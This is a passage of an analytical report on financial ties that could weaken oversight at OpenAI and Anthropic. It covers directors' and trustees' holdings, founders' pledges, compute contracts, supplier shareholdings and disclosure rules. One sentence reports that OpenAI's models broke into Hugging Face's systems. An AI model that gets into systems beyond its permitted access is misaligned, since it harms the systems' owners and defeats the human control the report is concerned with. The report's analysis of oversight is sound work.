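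Recusal has a different drawback on a small committee. If D'Angelo recused himself from an SSC decision because of his Cerebras shares, the four remaining members could split evenly. OpenAI hasn't published the rules that determine whether a tied vote would stop a release or let it go ahead. If a tie lets it go ahead, his recusal could make it easier to release a dangerous model.

Selling the shares would avoid these problems. When Henry Paulson left Goldman Sachs to become US Treasury secretary in 2006, he sold about $500 million of the bank's stock, and the law let him postpone the tax on his gains. OpenAI can't offer its directors that tax break. Altman would also struggle to sell a third of Helion, a private fusion company, quickly at a good price. Putting the shares in a trust that someone else manages wouldn't help much, since he would still know he owned a large part of the company.

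The best defense of overseers with ties is that nearly everyone who understands AI has worked for, invested in or sold something to the companies that build it. This is persuasive for Kolter and Christiano, whose technical knowledge would be very hard to replace. It explains the choice of two bankers less well, because large banks have many capable executives. OpenAI might reply that most big banks are now its customers or a rival's.

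### The OpenAI Startup Fund

Altman legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund, between 2021 and 2024. OpenAI launched it in 2021 with $100 million from Microsoft and other partners, to invest in young companies that build products with AI. OpenAI later said that it had put the fund in Altman's name because this was the quickest way to get started, and that he had no financial interest in it. A filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in late March 2024 showed that control had passed to Ian Hathaway, who worked at the fund.

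If OpenAI's explanation is right, Altman did not profit from the fund, and his ownership was barely a financial tie. But it gave him power over which startups received money. Those startups could also get early access to OpenAI's models, so a director with a stake in one of them would have had a reason to stay on good terms with him.

Helen Toner, an OpenAI director who voted to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, said on a podcast the following year that he hadn't told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She had fallen out with him by then, so she isn't a neutral witness. If she is right, the board relied on Altman to disclose his interests and he left this one out, so directors couldn't have enforced his recusal from decisions about the fund.

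No one has linked the fund to a decision about releasing a model. The transfer to Hathaway ended Altman's legal ownership and shows that at least some ties of this kind are easy to remove once they become public.

### Directors who run OpenAI's customers

Taylor co-founded and runs Sierra, which builds AI agents that answer companies' customer-service questions. Investors valued it at $10 billion in September 2025. If he owned a quarter of it, for example, his stake would be worth $2.5 billion, as much as Altman's three largest listed investments combined. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that Sierra is one of OpenAI's "Frontier Partners", which means it works with OpenAI on a platform for business customers.

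Taylor's tie to Sierra could bias him in either direction. Sierra would benefit from a better OpenAI model but suffer if OpenAI sold its own customer-service agents built on that model. Selling to businesses is one of OpenAI's main sources of revenue, so Taylor could hardly recuse himself from every discussion of it and remain a useful chair. His financial interest in a pure safety question is probably weaker, because Sierra can also use other labs' models.

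Ogunlesi has a financial interest in the AI industry as a whole. He runs Global Infrastructure Partners, an investment firm that owns energy and transport businesses and became part of BlackRock in 2024. In October 2025 the firm joined a group including Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI in a deal to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. If OpenAI delayed one model, rivals might use the spare capacity and the firm would lose little, but it would lose a lot if every lab slowed down. His tie therefore matters more for OpenAI's position on industry-wide safety rules than for a single release.

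OpenAI's two newest directors run large banks. Vélez founded the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Vince is chairman and chief executive of BNY, which holds assets for other financial institutions. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reads their appointments as preparation for a stock market listing. OpenAI features both banks as customers on its website, which may create conflicts of interest, according to Not For Private Gain.

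The bank ties are probably the weakest in the group. A bank would like a better model sooner, but it spends little on AI compared with its other costs, and an unsafe model could leak its customers' data or help criminals attack it. A bank may therefore even want more caution than OpenAI does. These ties would matter more if OpenAI gave the banks large discounts, because the directors would then have something to lose by annoying OpenAI's managers.

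### Anthropic's directors

Anthropic sold shares at $83 each in its public offering in November (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the founders' share counts from the registration statement. At the end of September, Dario Amodei had 240.6 million shares and his sister Daniela had 241.4 million, including some stock options. Each holding was worth about $20 billion at the offering price. Both were allowed to sell some shares in the offering, so they may own a little less now.

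If holding back a model lowered the share price by 5 percent, Dario Amodei would lose:

240.6 million × $83 × 0.05 = $1.0 billion

No outside overseer at either company is reported to hold a stake nearly that large. Anthropic's chief executive is expected to have a financial interest in the company, and the trust exists because he does. But he and his sister are also two of the seven directors who would vote on the delay.

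Yasmin Razavi is a partner at Spark Capital, a venture capital firm that invested in Anthropic. Before the offering, investors with preferred stock elected her to the board, as loops explains. Her firm makes money when Anthropic's shares rise, and her role on the board was to represent investors. Her financial tie is large but well known, so it probably does less damage than a smaller one that the other directors don't know about.

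The trust elects the remaining directors, and its members chose them for qualities such as independence. The promise to hold no Anthropic equity covers only the trustees, so they can elect directors whom the company pays partly in stock. Rijo notes that one of the contracts Anthropic filed with its registration statement covers directors' pay. As a listed company, Anthropic also has to publish what each director owns and earns, so investors will know more about these directors' finances than about those of the SSC's members.

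Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell are the most important directors for safety, because they make up the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, and a large contract between Novartis and Anthropic would give him a tie like Vince's. Drug companies are promising customers for Anthropic, which features Novartis's rival Lilly in its registration statement.

Liddell is a director of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, according to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Appoints Chris Liddell To Board Of Directors*. Like Helion, Commonwealth hopes to sell fusion power to data centers, and in 2025 Google agreed to buy some of its future output. The similarity with Altman's case is limited, because Altman owns a third of a company that negotiated directly with the lab he runs, while Liddell has a board seat at one that would benefit if the AI industry as a whole used more power.

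Reed Hastings co-founded Netflix and chaired it when he joined Anthropic's board in 2025. He had earlier served on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft, which now compete with Anthropic, but those seats matter only if he still holds a large amount of the companies' stock.

Jay Kreps, the trust's fourth director, ran the data software company Confluent, which IBM agreed to buy in December 2025. His resignation in May 2026 left the trust without a majority. loops presumes that he left because of a conflict of interest, which is plausible because IBM sells its own AI products. If so, Anthropic dealt with the conflict properly.

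### The trustees and their employers

When Ben Bernanke joined, Anthropic said it pays its trustees only for their time and service. A person familiar with the matter told Cory Weinberg, a business reporter, that the pay comes to hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The money gives a trustee a reason to keep her seat, but its value doesn't depend on the share price. The other trustees decide whether she stays, so she can annoy Anthropic's managers without automatically losing her income.

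A job at the company is a bigger reward, and one trustee has already taken one. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026. At the time, he was planning to lead two programs at Stanford University that summer, according to Anthropic (2026). In August, after about seven months of overseeing the company, he left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, as Kahn reports.

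There is no evidence that Cuéllar went easy on Anthropic while he was a trustee. The greater concern is that the remaining trustees now know the company may offer them a senior job, probably with stock. A trustee who hopes for such a job has a reason to be agreeable, and a ban on holding equity while serving doesn't remove that reason. Accountants in the United States face a stricter rule. If a member of a listed company's audit team takes a senior financial job at that company, the audit firm generally can't audit it for a year. A one-year waiting period for trustees would have kept Cuéllar out of his new post until August 2027.

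The trustees' main employers could also depend on money connected to Anthropic. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security. Bernanke is a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, and Stubbs is a professor at Harvard University.

Anthropic promises that its trustees have no financial stake in the company, but that wouldn't rule out a grant to Shah's charity or a research contract with Stubbs's university. Its announcements of Bernanke's and Cuéllar's appointments also leave out whether their employers receive money from Anthropic. A list of such payments, published every year, would show whether there are any.

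Money from Anthropic's investors is easier to trace. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, is the main funder of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving has made grants to Fontaine's think tank and to the Centre for Effective Altruism, whose chief executive, Zachary Robinson, was one of the first trustees. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker, is married to Daniela Amodei and now works at Anthropic.

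These connections are probably less serious than they look. Most of Moskovitz's wealth comes from Facebook, so the grants would continue even if Anthropic's shares fell. The grantmaker has also spent heavily on reducing the risks of advanced AI, so a trustee who wanted to please it might well be tougher on Anthropic. But the connections suggest that the trustees and founders belong to a fairly small social world, and Hwang and Kim found weaker oversight on boards with social ties to the chief executive.

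### The founders' pledges

The largest future tie between Anthropic and its trustees may come from the founders' generosity. The seven founders hold about 1.69 billion shares between them, so at the offering price their pledge to give away 80 percent is worth:

1.69 billion × $83 × 0.80 = $112 billion

At that price, the shares in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund are worth another $70 billion, which brings the total to $182 billion, close to the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake. The fund will give money to charities and perhaps to workers who lose their jobs because of AI. OpenAI's charitable money belongs to the foundation that oversees the company, while Anthropic's will come from the people the trustees are supposed to check, or from a fund the company created.

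If the founders spread their gifts over 20 years, they would give away $5.6 billion a year. A think tank with an annual budget of $20 million that received a thousandth of that would get $5.6 million, more than a quarter of its budget. Its chief executive would have a reason to care about Anthropic's share price even if she owned none of the stock, and a reason to stay on good terms with the founders, because they would choose who received the money.

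Shah's charity is a plausible recipient of donations, since global health is one of the most popular causes among donors like those who funded Anthropic early on. Fontaine's work on AI and national security would also be natural for the founders to support. The possibility of a gift is awkward even if neither man has asked for one or expects one. Anuradha Mittal's nonprofit had a similar tie to Ben & Jerry's, which gave Unilever something to threaten.

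The pledges reduce the founders' financial interest. If Dario Amodei gives away four fifths of his shares, he would bear only $200 million of the $1 billion loss in the earlier example, and the charities would bear the other $800 million. He might still mind their loss, since he presumably wants them to do well. A founder who believes his gifts will save lives could find it easier to justify a risky release than one who only wants to be rich.

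Founders can also give shares away and keep the votes. Dario Amodei has already moved 4.6 million shares, worth about $380 million at the offering price, into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which a donor recommends grants. Rijo found that two charities gave Amodei irrevocable authority to vote their shares. If the founders made all their gifts this way, they would keep the votes while the charities bore the losses from any fall in the share price.

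The founders could deal with much of this by promising not to fund any trustee's employer during the trustee's term and for several years afterward. The Public Benefit Fund could adopt the same rule. The rule would cost some good charities a lot of money, and a few people might decline to become trustees because of it. Shah, for example, might have to choose between overseeing Anthropic and leading a charity that could use the Anthropic founders' money to treat sick people.

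## Compute contracts, supplier shareholdings and investor rights

Even an overseer who owns no shares and expects no gifts must work within the lab's contracts. AI labs buy computing capacity years ahead, often from companies that also invest in them. These deals can constrain oversight in three ways. Fixed payments are due even if the lab earns less than planned. Some financing arrives only if the lab keeps growing or installing chips. Investors may also hold rights over the choice of directors, the lab's technology or its future funding.

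### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

Anthropic has signed about $900 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. Zinner, citing the final prospectus, puts the part due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026 at $70.7 billion. The payments then get larger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $451.6 billion falls due by the end of 2030. After the first year, that averages:

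($451.6 billion − $70.7 billion) ÷ 3.25 years = $117 billion a year

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion, so it has to grow a lot just to pay for the computing it has already ordered. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," it wrote in its S-1 filing. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts this with the freedom of Anthropic's customers, most of whom pay by usage and many of whom can cut back or leave at short notice.

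Anthropic's strictest compute contracts require it to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $47.2 billion with Microsoft by June 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, explains that Anthropic can end these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the problem, although it can also drop parts of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft fails to deliver. Deciding that its next model is too dangerous to train would not allow Anthropic to end the contracts.

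Other deals are easier to cancel. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI subsidiary and a direct competitor, but from early 2027 either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), $213.8 billion of Anthropic's total commitments depends on conditions or comes with a usable right to terminate. Only about $4.3 billion of that falls due in the first year, so most of the spending due that year is firmly committed.

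### What it would cost to delay one model

The first year's commitments work out at:

$70.7 billion ÷ 365 = $194 million a day

A three-month safety delay would cost Anthropic whatever revenue it lost by not having the new model on sale, minus anything it saved by not running it. Anthropic owes $194 million a day, or nearly $18 billion over the three months, whether or not it releases the model. A manager who opposed the delay might tell the board that the delay would cost that much, but this would be wrong.

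Most of the computers would stay busy during a delay, serving older models, running experiments and carrying out the extra safety tests. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development, about four times what it cost to serve its customers. If a delay reduced its need for computing, Anthropic could also let some of its short-term contracts lapse. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that it used $5 billion of capacity under such contracts in the third quarter, at much higher prices than it pays under long ones.

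Revenue gives a better estimate of the cost. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third. Suppose a single new model had caused all of that growth, which is surely too generous, and Anthropic had held it back for the whole quarter:

$17.0 billion − $11.6 billion = $5.4 billion

Committed payments of $194 million a day would total $17.8 billion over those 92 days, more than three times as much. If the model had caused only a fifth of the growth, the delay would have cost about $1.1 billion in revenue.

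This method could understate the harm of falling behind a rival. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter partly because its models compared poorly with OpenAI's, and customers who switch may not come back when the delayed model appears. A director can reasonably worry about that, but it is a guess about competitors and customers, and she should ask managers to defend it as a guess.

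An overseer can delay one release fairly cheaply, but the contracts would matter much more in a general slowdown. If Anthropic stopped training larger models for two years, it would still owe the minimum payments for capacity it had ordered partly to train them. Each contract the managers sign therefore makes it more expensive to slow AI development.

### Suppliers that own Anthropic stock

After Anthropic's listing in November 2026, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company and Google owned 13.4 percent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, takes these figures from the final prospectus and values the stakes at about $161 billion and $147 billion. Amazon's share would rise to 23.6 percent if all its convertible notes (loans that turn into shares) converted at once. An ownership cap currently prevents this, but Amazon can waive it.

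Seven suppliers and partners bought another $26 billion of stock alongside the public offering. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, lists what each one paid:

| Buyer | Amount | Business connection |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $10 billion | sells cloud capacity, including its own AI chips (TPUs) |
| Nvidia | $10 billion | makes chips that Anthropic uses through cloud companies |
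| AMD | $2.5 billion | supplies AI chips |
| Broadcom | $1 billion | leases TPU equipment to Anthropic |
| Microsoft | $1 billion | sells cloud capacity |
| Micron | $1 billion | makes memory for AI chips |
| TSMC Partners | $0.5 billion | is part of TSMC, which manufactures AI chips |

All of these shares, like Amazon's and Google's older ones, are non-voting Class N stock.

Suppliers that own shares in AI labs have mixed interests in faster releases. If a delay lowered Anthropic's share price by 5 percent, Amazon would lose about $8 billion on paper, but it would still collect its minimum payments. Amazon and Google also sell models that compete with Claude, and a delay to Claude could help Google's Gemini. Nvidia and AMD have a simpler interest in rapid expansion, because their future sales depend on it.

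The cloud providers also have influence as sales channels. In the first nine months of 2026, about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue came through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft marketplaces. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the three companies' overlapping roles create conflicts of interest that are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about.

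Broadcom combines the most roles. It develops TPUs with Google and leases the equipment to Anthropic for about $125.2 billion over five years. It has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion toward the rent, and it now owns stock as well. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a plan for banks and the investment firm Blackstone to finance a new company that will buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom will support the chips' resale value, which protects the senior lenders if the equipment is worth less than they expected.

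Broadcom could therefore lose as a seller, lender, guarantor and shareholder if Anthropic stopped growing. Anthropic is on course to become the largest customer of Broadcom's chip design business in 2027, according to *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story carried by KSL News. None of this gives Broadcom a vote on model releases, but Anthropic's managers, who brief the board, have good reason to keep Broadcom happy.

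### Money that depends on growth or delivery

Google has promised Anthropic up to $10 billion more, half the amount available before Google bought shares at the listing. Google can defer some of this money if Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months falls short of set targets. Anthropic says it has always exceeded them. Rijo found that the published contract omits the targets, so outsiders can't tell how close a delay in releasing a new model would bring Anthropic to missing one. A three-month delay probably wouldn't cause a miss, because the test covers a full year and customers would keep paying for existing models.

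Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips. It paid $2.5 billion of that at the listing without waiting for those milestones, so only the other half still depends on them.

The Amazon and AMD conditions reward Anthropic for adding computers. The board could hold back a finished model for six months and still meet all of them, but it might miss some if it expanded its data centers more slowly. The amounts are also modest for Anthropic. The remaining money from Google, Amazon and AMD comes to $27.5 billion, while Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). It raised about $117 billion more in November.

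Broadcom's loan has harsher terms. Anthropic can use it only to pay Broadcom's rent. The interest rate is 9 percent in normal conditions and 13 percent on notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", and Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter. Over five years, each $1 billion borrowed would grow as follows:

$1 billion × (1 + 0.09 ÷ 4)^20 = $1.56 billion

$1 billion × (1 + 0.13 ÷ 4)^20 = $1.90 billion

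Some defaults could also make much of the rent due immediately and limit Anthropic's use of the loan to pay it. If a very long pause left Anthropic short of money, it might lose access to the loan just when it needed it. A delay of a few months wouldn't bring Anthropic close to running short.

### OpenAI's investors and suppliers

If Microsoft bought none of the shares OpenAI sold in March 2026, its stake in OpenAI Group would have fallen from roughly 27 percent to about 23 percent. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology may matter more than its shares. Under terms the companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI).

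Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models could weaken OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, because Microsoft answers to its own board. The companies said that Microsoft's rights to later models came with "appropriate safety guardrails" but did not publish the details, so it is unclear whether Microsoft could offer customers a model that the committee had halted.

Microsoft also gained from a change in who decides when AGI has arrived. OpenAI's nonprofit board used to decide this alone, and Microsoft's license didn't cover AGI. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. This is a sensible precaution against a self-serving announcement, but the board gave up sole control of a decision that could have cost OpenAI's largest investor a great deal of money.

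OpenAI's computing bill is harder to assess than Anthropic's. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of signed contracts, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. The total treats upper limits as if OpenAI will spend them in full. But it may also omit some commitments, since the same tracker counts only $671.5 billion for Anthropic, whose own filing gives $900 billion. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the cancellation terms for most of its contracts. Without those terms and a payment schedule, outsiders can't calculate a figure comparable to Anthropic's $194 million a day.

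In September 2025, Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. The plan would have tied this funding to the pace of construction, but it never became a final contract. Nvidia instead invested $30 billion in the funding round that OpenAI completed in March 2026.

AMD's October 2025 deal with OpenAI instead lets the customer earn shares in the supplier. OpenAI can buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a cent each as it installs up to six gigawatts of AMD's chips and AMD's share price reaches certain targets. If OpenAI installed the chips more slowly, it could lose the right to buy some of those shares.

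Senator Elizabeth Warren has criticized OpenAI's deals as circular spending, in which suppliers invest in a lab that then spends the money on their products. Broadcom's loan to Anthropic is an even clearer example. Such financing is not inherently dishonest, and for a century car makers have lent customers the money to buy their cars. The usual worry is that it makes demand look stronger than it is and spreads the losses if demand falls. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co told Reuters that the industry's financing had become "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies.

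Circular spending also gives an overseer another financial risk to consider. If a lab paused for a year, its suppliers could lose sales while their investments in the lab lost value. They would then have less money to put into the lab's next funding round. Managers could cite this to argue against a long pause even if the lab had plenty of cash.

### How well these arrangements protect overseers

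The case that Anthropic's overseers are safe from this pressure rests on the company's cash, the number of its suppliers and those suppliers' lack of votes. The cash is the best protection. If Anthropic earned nothing, its September reserves and the money from the listing would cover its computing commitments for about two and a half years, not counting salaries and other costs. Dario Amodei has also said that the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay its bills if demand disappoints. Managers couldn't honestly tell the board that a three-month delay threatened Anthropic's survival. OpenAI's overseers may be less protected, but the company hasn't published comparable accounts.

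Using several suppliers only partly reduces Anthropic's dependence on them. Anthropic spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*), so no single chip maker can shut it down. But it can't easily switch suppliers, because it has promised three cloud companies at least $278.5 billion and spare capacity is scarce. KSL News' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* quotes Anthropic's forecast that computing supply will be the main limit on AI's growth. Long contracts do give Anthropic some protection, since Broadcom can't cancel its lease unless Anthropic defaults.

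Amazon and Google hold non-voting stock, so they can't vote in board elections, but they can still defer funding, give other customers priority for new chips or promote a competing model. Zinner points out that having such rights isn't evidence of using them.

No public evidence shows that a supplier or investor has used a contract, a shareholding or a funding condition to change a decision about whether a particular model was safe to release. This is only mildly reassuring, because such pressure could be hard to see from outside. If Google deferred a payment, for example, it could cite a revenue target that the public can't see.

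The nearest known case is Microsoft's 2022 test of an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India, which it ran before a safety board it shared with OpenAI had reviewed the test. The New York Times reported this in 2024, and Microsoft confirmed it after an initial denial. Microsoft already had access to the model, so it didn't need to pressure the overseers.

There is better evidence that investors have influenced the structure of oversight. Microsoft's offer of jobs to OpenAI's staff in November 2023 strengthened Altman's position against the board that had dismissed him. In 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank led a planned $40 billion investment in OpenAI, on terms that would have cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October. SoftBank's deadline gave OpenAI's directors a financial reason to agree on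 a new structure, but it didn't settle what that structure would be, since the attorneys general still won concessions.

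## What disclosure rules reveal and what they leave out

Outsiders can work out what Anthropic owes its suppliers each day but not what OpenAI owes, mainly because Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and OpenAI hasn't yet. A company that raises money from the public has to disclose far more than one that raises it privately, however large the private company is. These rules protect investors, so they are good at exposing ties that could cost shareholders money, but they weren't designed to show whether a tie might weaken a safety decision.

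### What the rules cover

The OpenAI Foundation's annual tax return, Form 990, lists each director's pay but not their investments. If a director took no pay from the Foundation and owned $50 million of stock in a chip supplier, the return would show the zero pay but not the stock.

A listed company has to disclose more than a private one, including its directors' shareholdings and pay and its most important contracts. Anthropic's "controlled company" exemption doesn't excuse it from reporting those shareholdings. But when a listed company calls a director independent, investors still learn little about her holdings in other companies.

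OpenAI's restructuring agreements with California and Delaware require reporting meant for the public instead of investors. OpenAI Group must publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward its mission. According to Not For Private Gain, the company had published none by September 2026, and the first year ended in late October. The coalition asked OpenAI to use the report to explain how directors who serve on both boards handle their divided loyalties, which directors count as independent, and by what standard. OpenAI could probably meet the requirement without answering, for example by describing the Foundation's grants for medical research.

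The attorneys general meet regularly with OpenAI's leaders and can ask about anything from the conflict-of-interest policy to a director's shares in a supplier. These meetings may be the most useful check in the agreements, but the public doesn't hear the answers and can't tell whether the officials have asked the right questions.

California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI deal with the risks of the models themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with both, describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. This disclosure could be more useful than a list of directors' shares, because it gives outsiders something to compare with what the company does. But it doesn't help them learn whether the people making the decisions have a financial interest in the outcome.

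OpenAI can face penalties under SB 53 if it breaks its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise less. The coalition Not For Private Gain compared that framework, published in May 2026, with OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. In the older one, OpenAI commits to stop developing a model that reaches certain critical capabilities and to work with outside testers. The coalition found no commitment to stop in the newer one, and OpenAI says there only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders. The newer framework also mostly covers released models, though it includes some risks from models OpenAI uses internally.

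OpenAI's older policy, which makes stronger promises, remains in effect, but the company has put weaker ones in the document that carries legal penalties. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI asked California's governor to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI Report Card* lists shutdown controls and independent audits among its proposals.

### How six ties became public

The table shows how outsiders learned about six financial ties at the two companies.

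| Tie | How it became public | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|
| The Anthropic founders' shares | registration statement, October 2026 | mandatory filing |
| The pay of Anthropic's trustees | an unnamed person gave a reporter the rough amount | journalism |
| Sam Altman's proposal that OpenAI invest in Helion | Wall Street Journal report, April 2026 | journalism |
| Shares in Cerebras owned by Altman, Greg Brockman and Adam D'Angelo | documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit | court evidence |
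| Brockman's share of Altman's family fund | Musk's lawsuit, May 2026 | court evidence |
| OpenAI's business with the banks that David Vélez and Robin Vince run | customer profiles on OpenAI's website | voluntary statement |

Only one of the six ties in the table came to light through a mandatory filing, and it concerned the company that was about to go public. Six hand-picked cases can't show how often each route reveals a tie, and the table leaves out any ties that nobody has found. But at OpenAI, the public has mostly depended on reporters and one determined opponent to learn about these ties.

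*OpenAI Report Card* slightly overstates the trial's role when it says the trial also revealed Altman's tie to Helion and Bret Taylor's tie to Sierra. The Journal had described the Helion proposal before the court saw the list of Altman's holdings, and Taylor runs Sierra openly. The trial mainly added amounts and sworn testimony, which are harder to dismiss than a newspaper's unnamed sources.

Ordinary disclosure rules might easily miss Brockman's financial tie to Altman. In a letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026) noted trial evidence that Brockman holds stakes in two startups Altman backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund. The fund stake isn't in itself a deal between OpenAI and another company, so a policy on such deals might not cover it. Brockman is one of the people best placed to warn the board if Altman's investments distort his decisions, but he would be reporting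 on someone whose fund he partly owns.

Lawsuits are an unreliable source of information about overseers' financial ties. Musk, who sued OpenAI, owned a competing lab and could afford a long case, unlike most people with a complaint about an AI company. Even so, his lawyers could demand only records relevant to his claims. Anthropic's trustees have not been through a similar trial, so the shorter list of known ties at Anthropic is weaker evidence of independence than it appears.

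### What Anthropic's listing brought into the open

Anthropic filed its registration statement publicly on October 26, 2026, a few weeks before it sold shares. The filing and its exhibits disclosed the founders' shareholdings, the five classes of stock, the minimum payments to cloud companies and the terms of Broadcom's loan.

They also got official accounts. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a study of how AI companies' legal structures affect their conduct, cites an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Her figures for OpenAI come from newspapers and PitchBook, a private data service. They include a $5 billion loss "in 2025" from a page she last visited in June of that year, so it can't be a full-year result. The same footnote gives revenue of $3.7 billion and a loss margin of 134 percent for 2024:

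$3.7 billion × 1.34 = $5.0 billion

The loss therefore almost certainly belongs to 2024. This is a small slip in a careful report, but it shows how little outsiders can check when a company doesn't publish its accounts.

Official accounts also let journalists check a claim that Anthropic couldn't afford a safety delay, while outsiders would have to guess whether a similar claim at OpenAI was true.

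The filing has gaps besides the revenue targets missing from Google's contract. On the cover, Anthropic describes the trust as "intended to operate" as an independent body of financially disinterested trustees. This is a statement of purpose and doesn't disclose whether a trustee's main employer receives money from Anthropic or its founders. The cover also carries the standard warning that no regulator has judged whether the prospectus is accurate or complete. Investors who lose money because of a false statement can sue, but someone harmed by a badly overseen model would need a different legal claim.

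### What OpenAI hasn't published

OpenAI had confidentially filed its own listing documents by June 8, 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). A confidential filing lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, review the documents before the public sees them. There was no sign of a public version in early December. Not For Private Gain expected an offering in 2027 or sooner, citing press reports.

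A public filing would probably show which directors OpenAI considers independent and whether it has formed the three committees of independent directors it promised the attorneys general. It might also show what the conflict-of-interest policy requires, and so whether Altman's recusals followed the policy or went beyond it.

The documents might reveal less about the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), because disclosure rules for a listed company focus on its own directors and managers, and Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano sit only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI could voluntarily publish both men's relevant holdings. Not For Private Gain also calls on OpenAI to confirm that the SSC's contractual power over the Group would survive a listing, which matters more than any one person's shares.

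### The House and state inquiries

James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman on May 8, 2026, during the trial. He asked for a briefing by May 22 on the audit committee that reviews possible conflicts among OpenAI's directors and officers. He also requested all documents about that committee and every conflict-of-interest policy the company had used for directors and officers since 2015. Wieder's *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* also reports that OpenAI had never disclosed the audit committee's findings and didn't immediately comment on the letter.

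The committee's concern was whether companies use a nonprofit's money to inflate the value of startups in which their own executives have invested. Its main example came from the Journal. Altman had reportedly proposed that OpenAI put about $500 million into Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times what the company had been worth. OpenAI would have bought a small part of it:

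$0.5 billion ÷ $35 billion = 1.4 percent

That purchase would have set a new price for everyone else's shares. Six times the value of Altman's stake in the list shown to the court is:

$1.65 billion × 6 = $9.9 billion

Most of that increase would have existed only on paper unless other buyers accepted the same price. The letter includes no questions about decisions to release models.

The letter also describes a drawback of relying on lawsuits. According to the Journal, some OpenAI employees stayed out of an online chat about the Helion investment because they worried their comments might end up in court. The threat of disclosure may therefore have kept objections out of the written records that directors and investigators would have checked.

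All of the committee's information about Altman's investments came from the Journal and Reuters. Congress can demand documents that reporters can't get, so the inquiry could have produced something new. But Comer's letter was a request, not a subpoena. *OpenAI Report Card*, published about six months later, mentions the committee's investigation but cites no findings from it.

Republican attorneys general also wrote to the SEC, asking it to scrutinize Altman's business dealings before OpenAI's listing. Accounts differ on whether six or ten signed, and *OpenAI Report Card* says ten. Their timing was sensible, because a company has a strong reason to satisfy the regulator before it lists. The report card doesn't mention a response from the SEC.

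The Federal Trade Commission has looked at safety more directly. On October 14, it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and safeguards, as part of a wider investigation. The documents could show what managers told the overseers before an incident, though the agency may never publish them.

### Conflict rules for outside assessors

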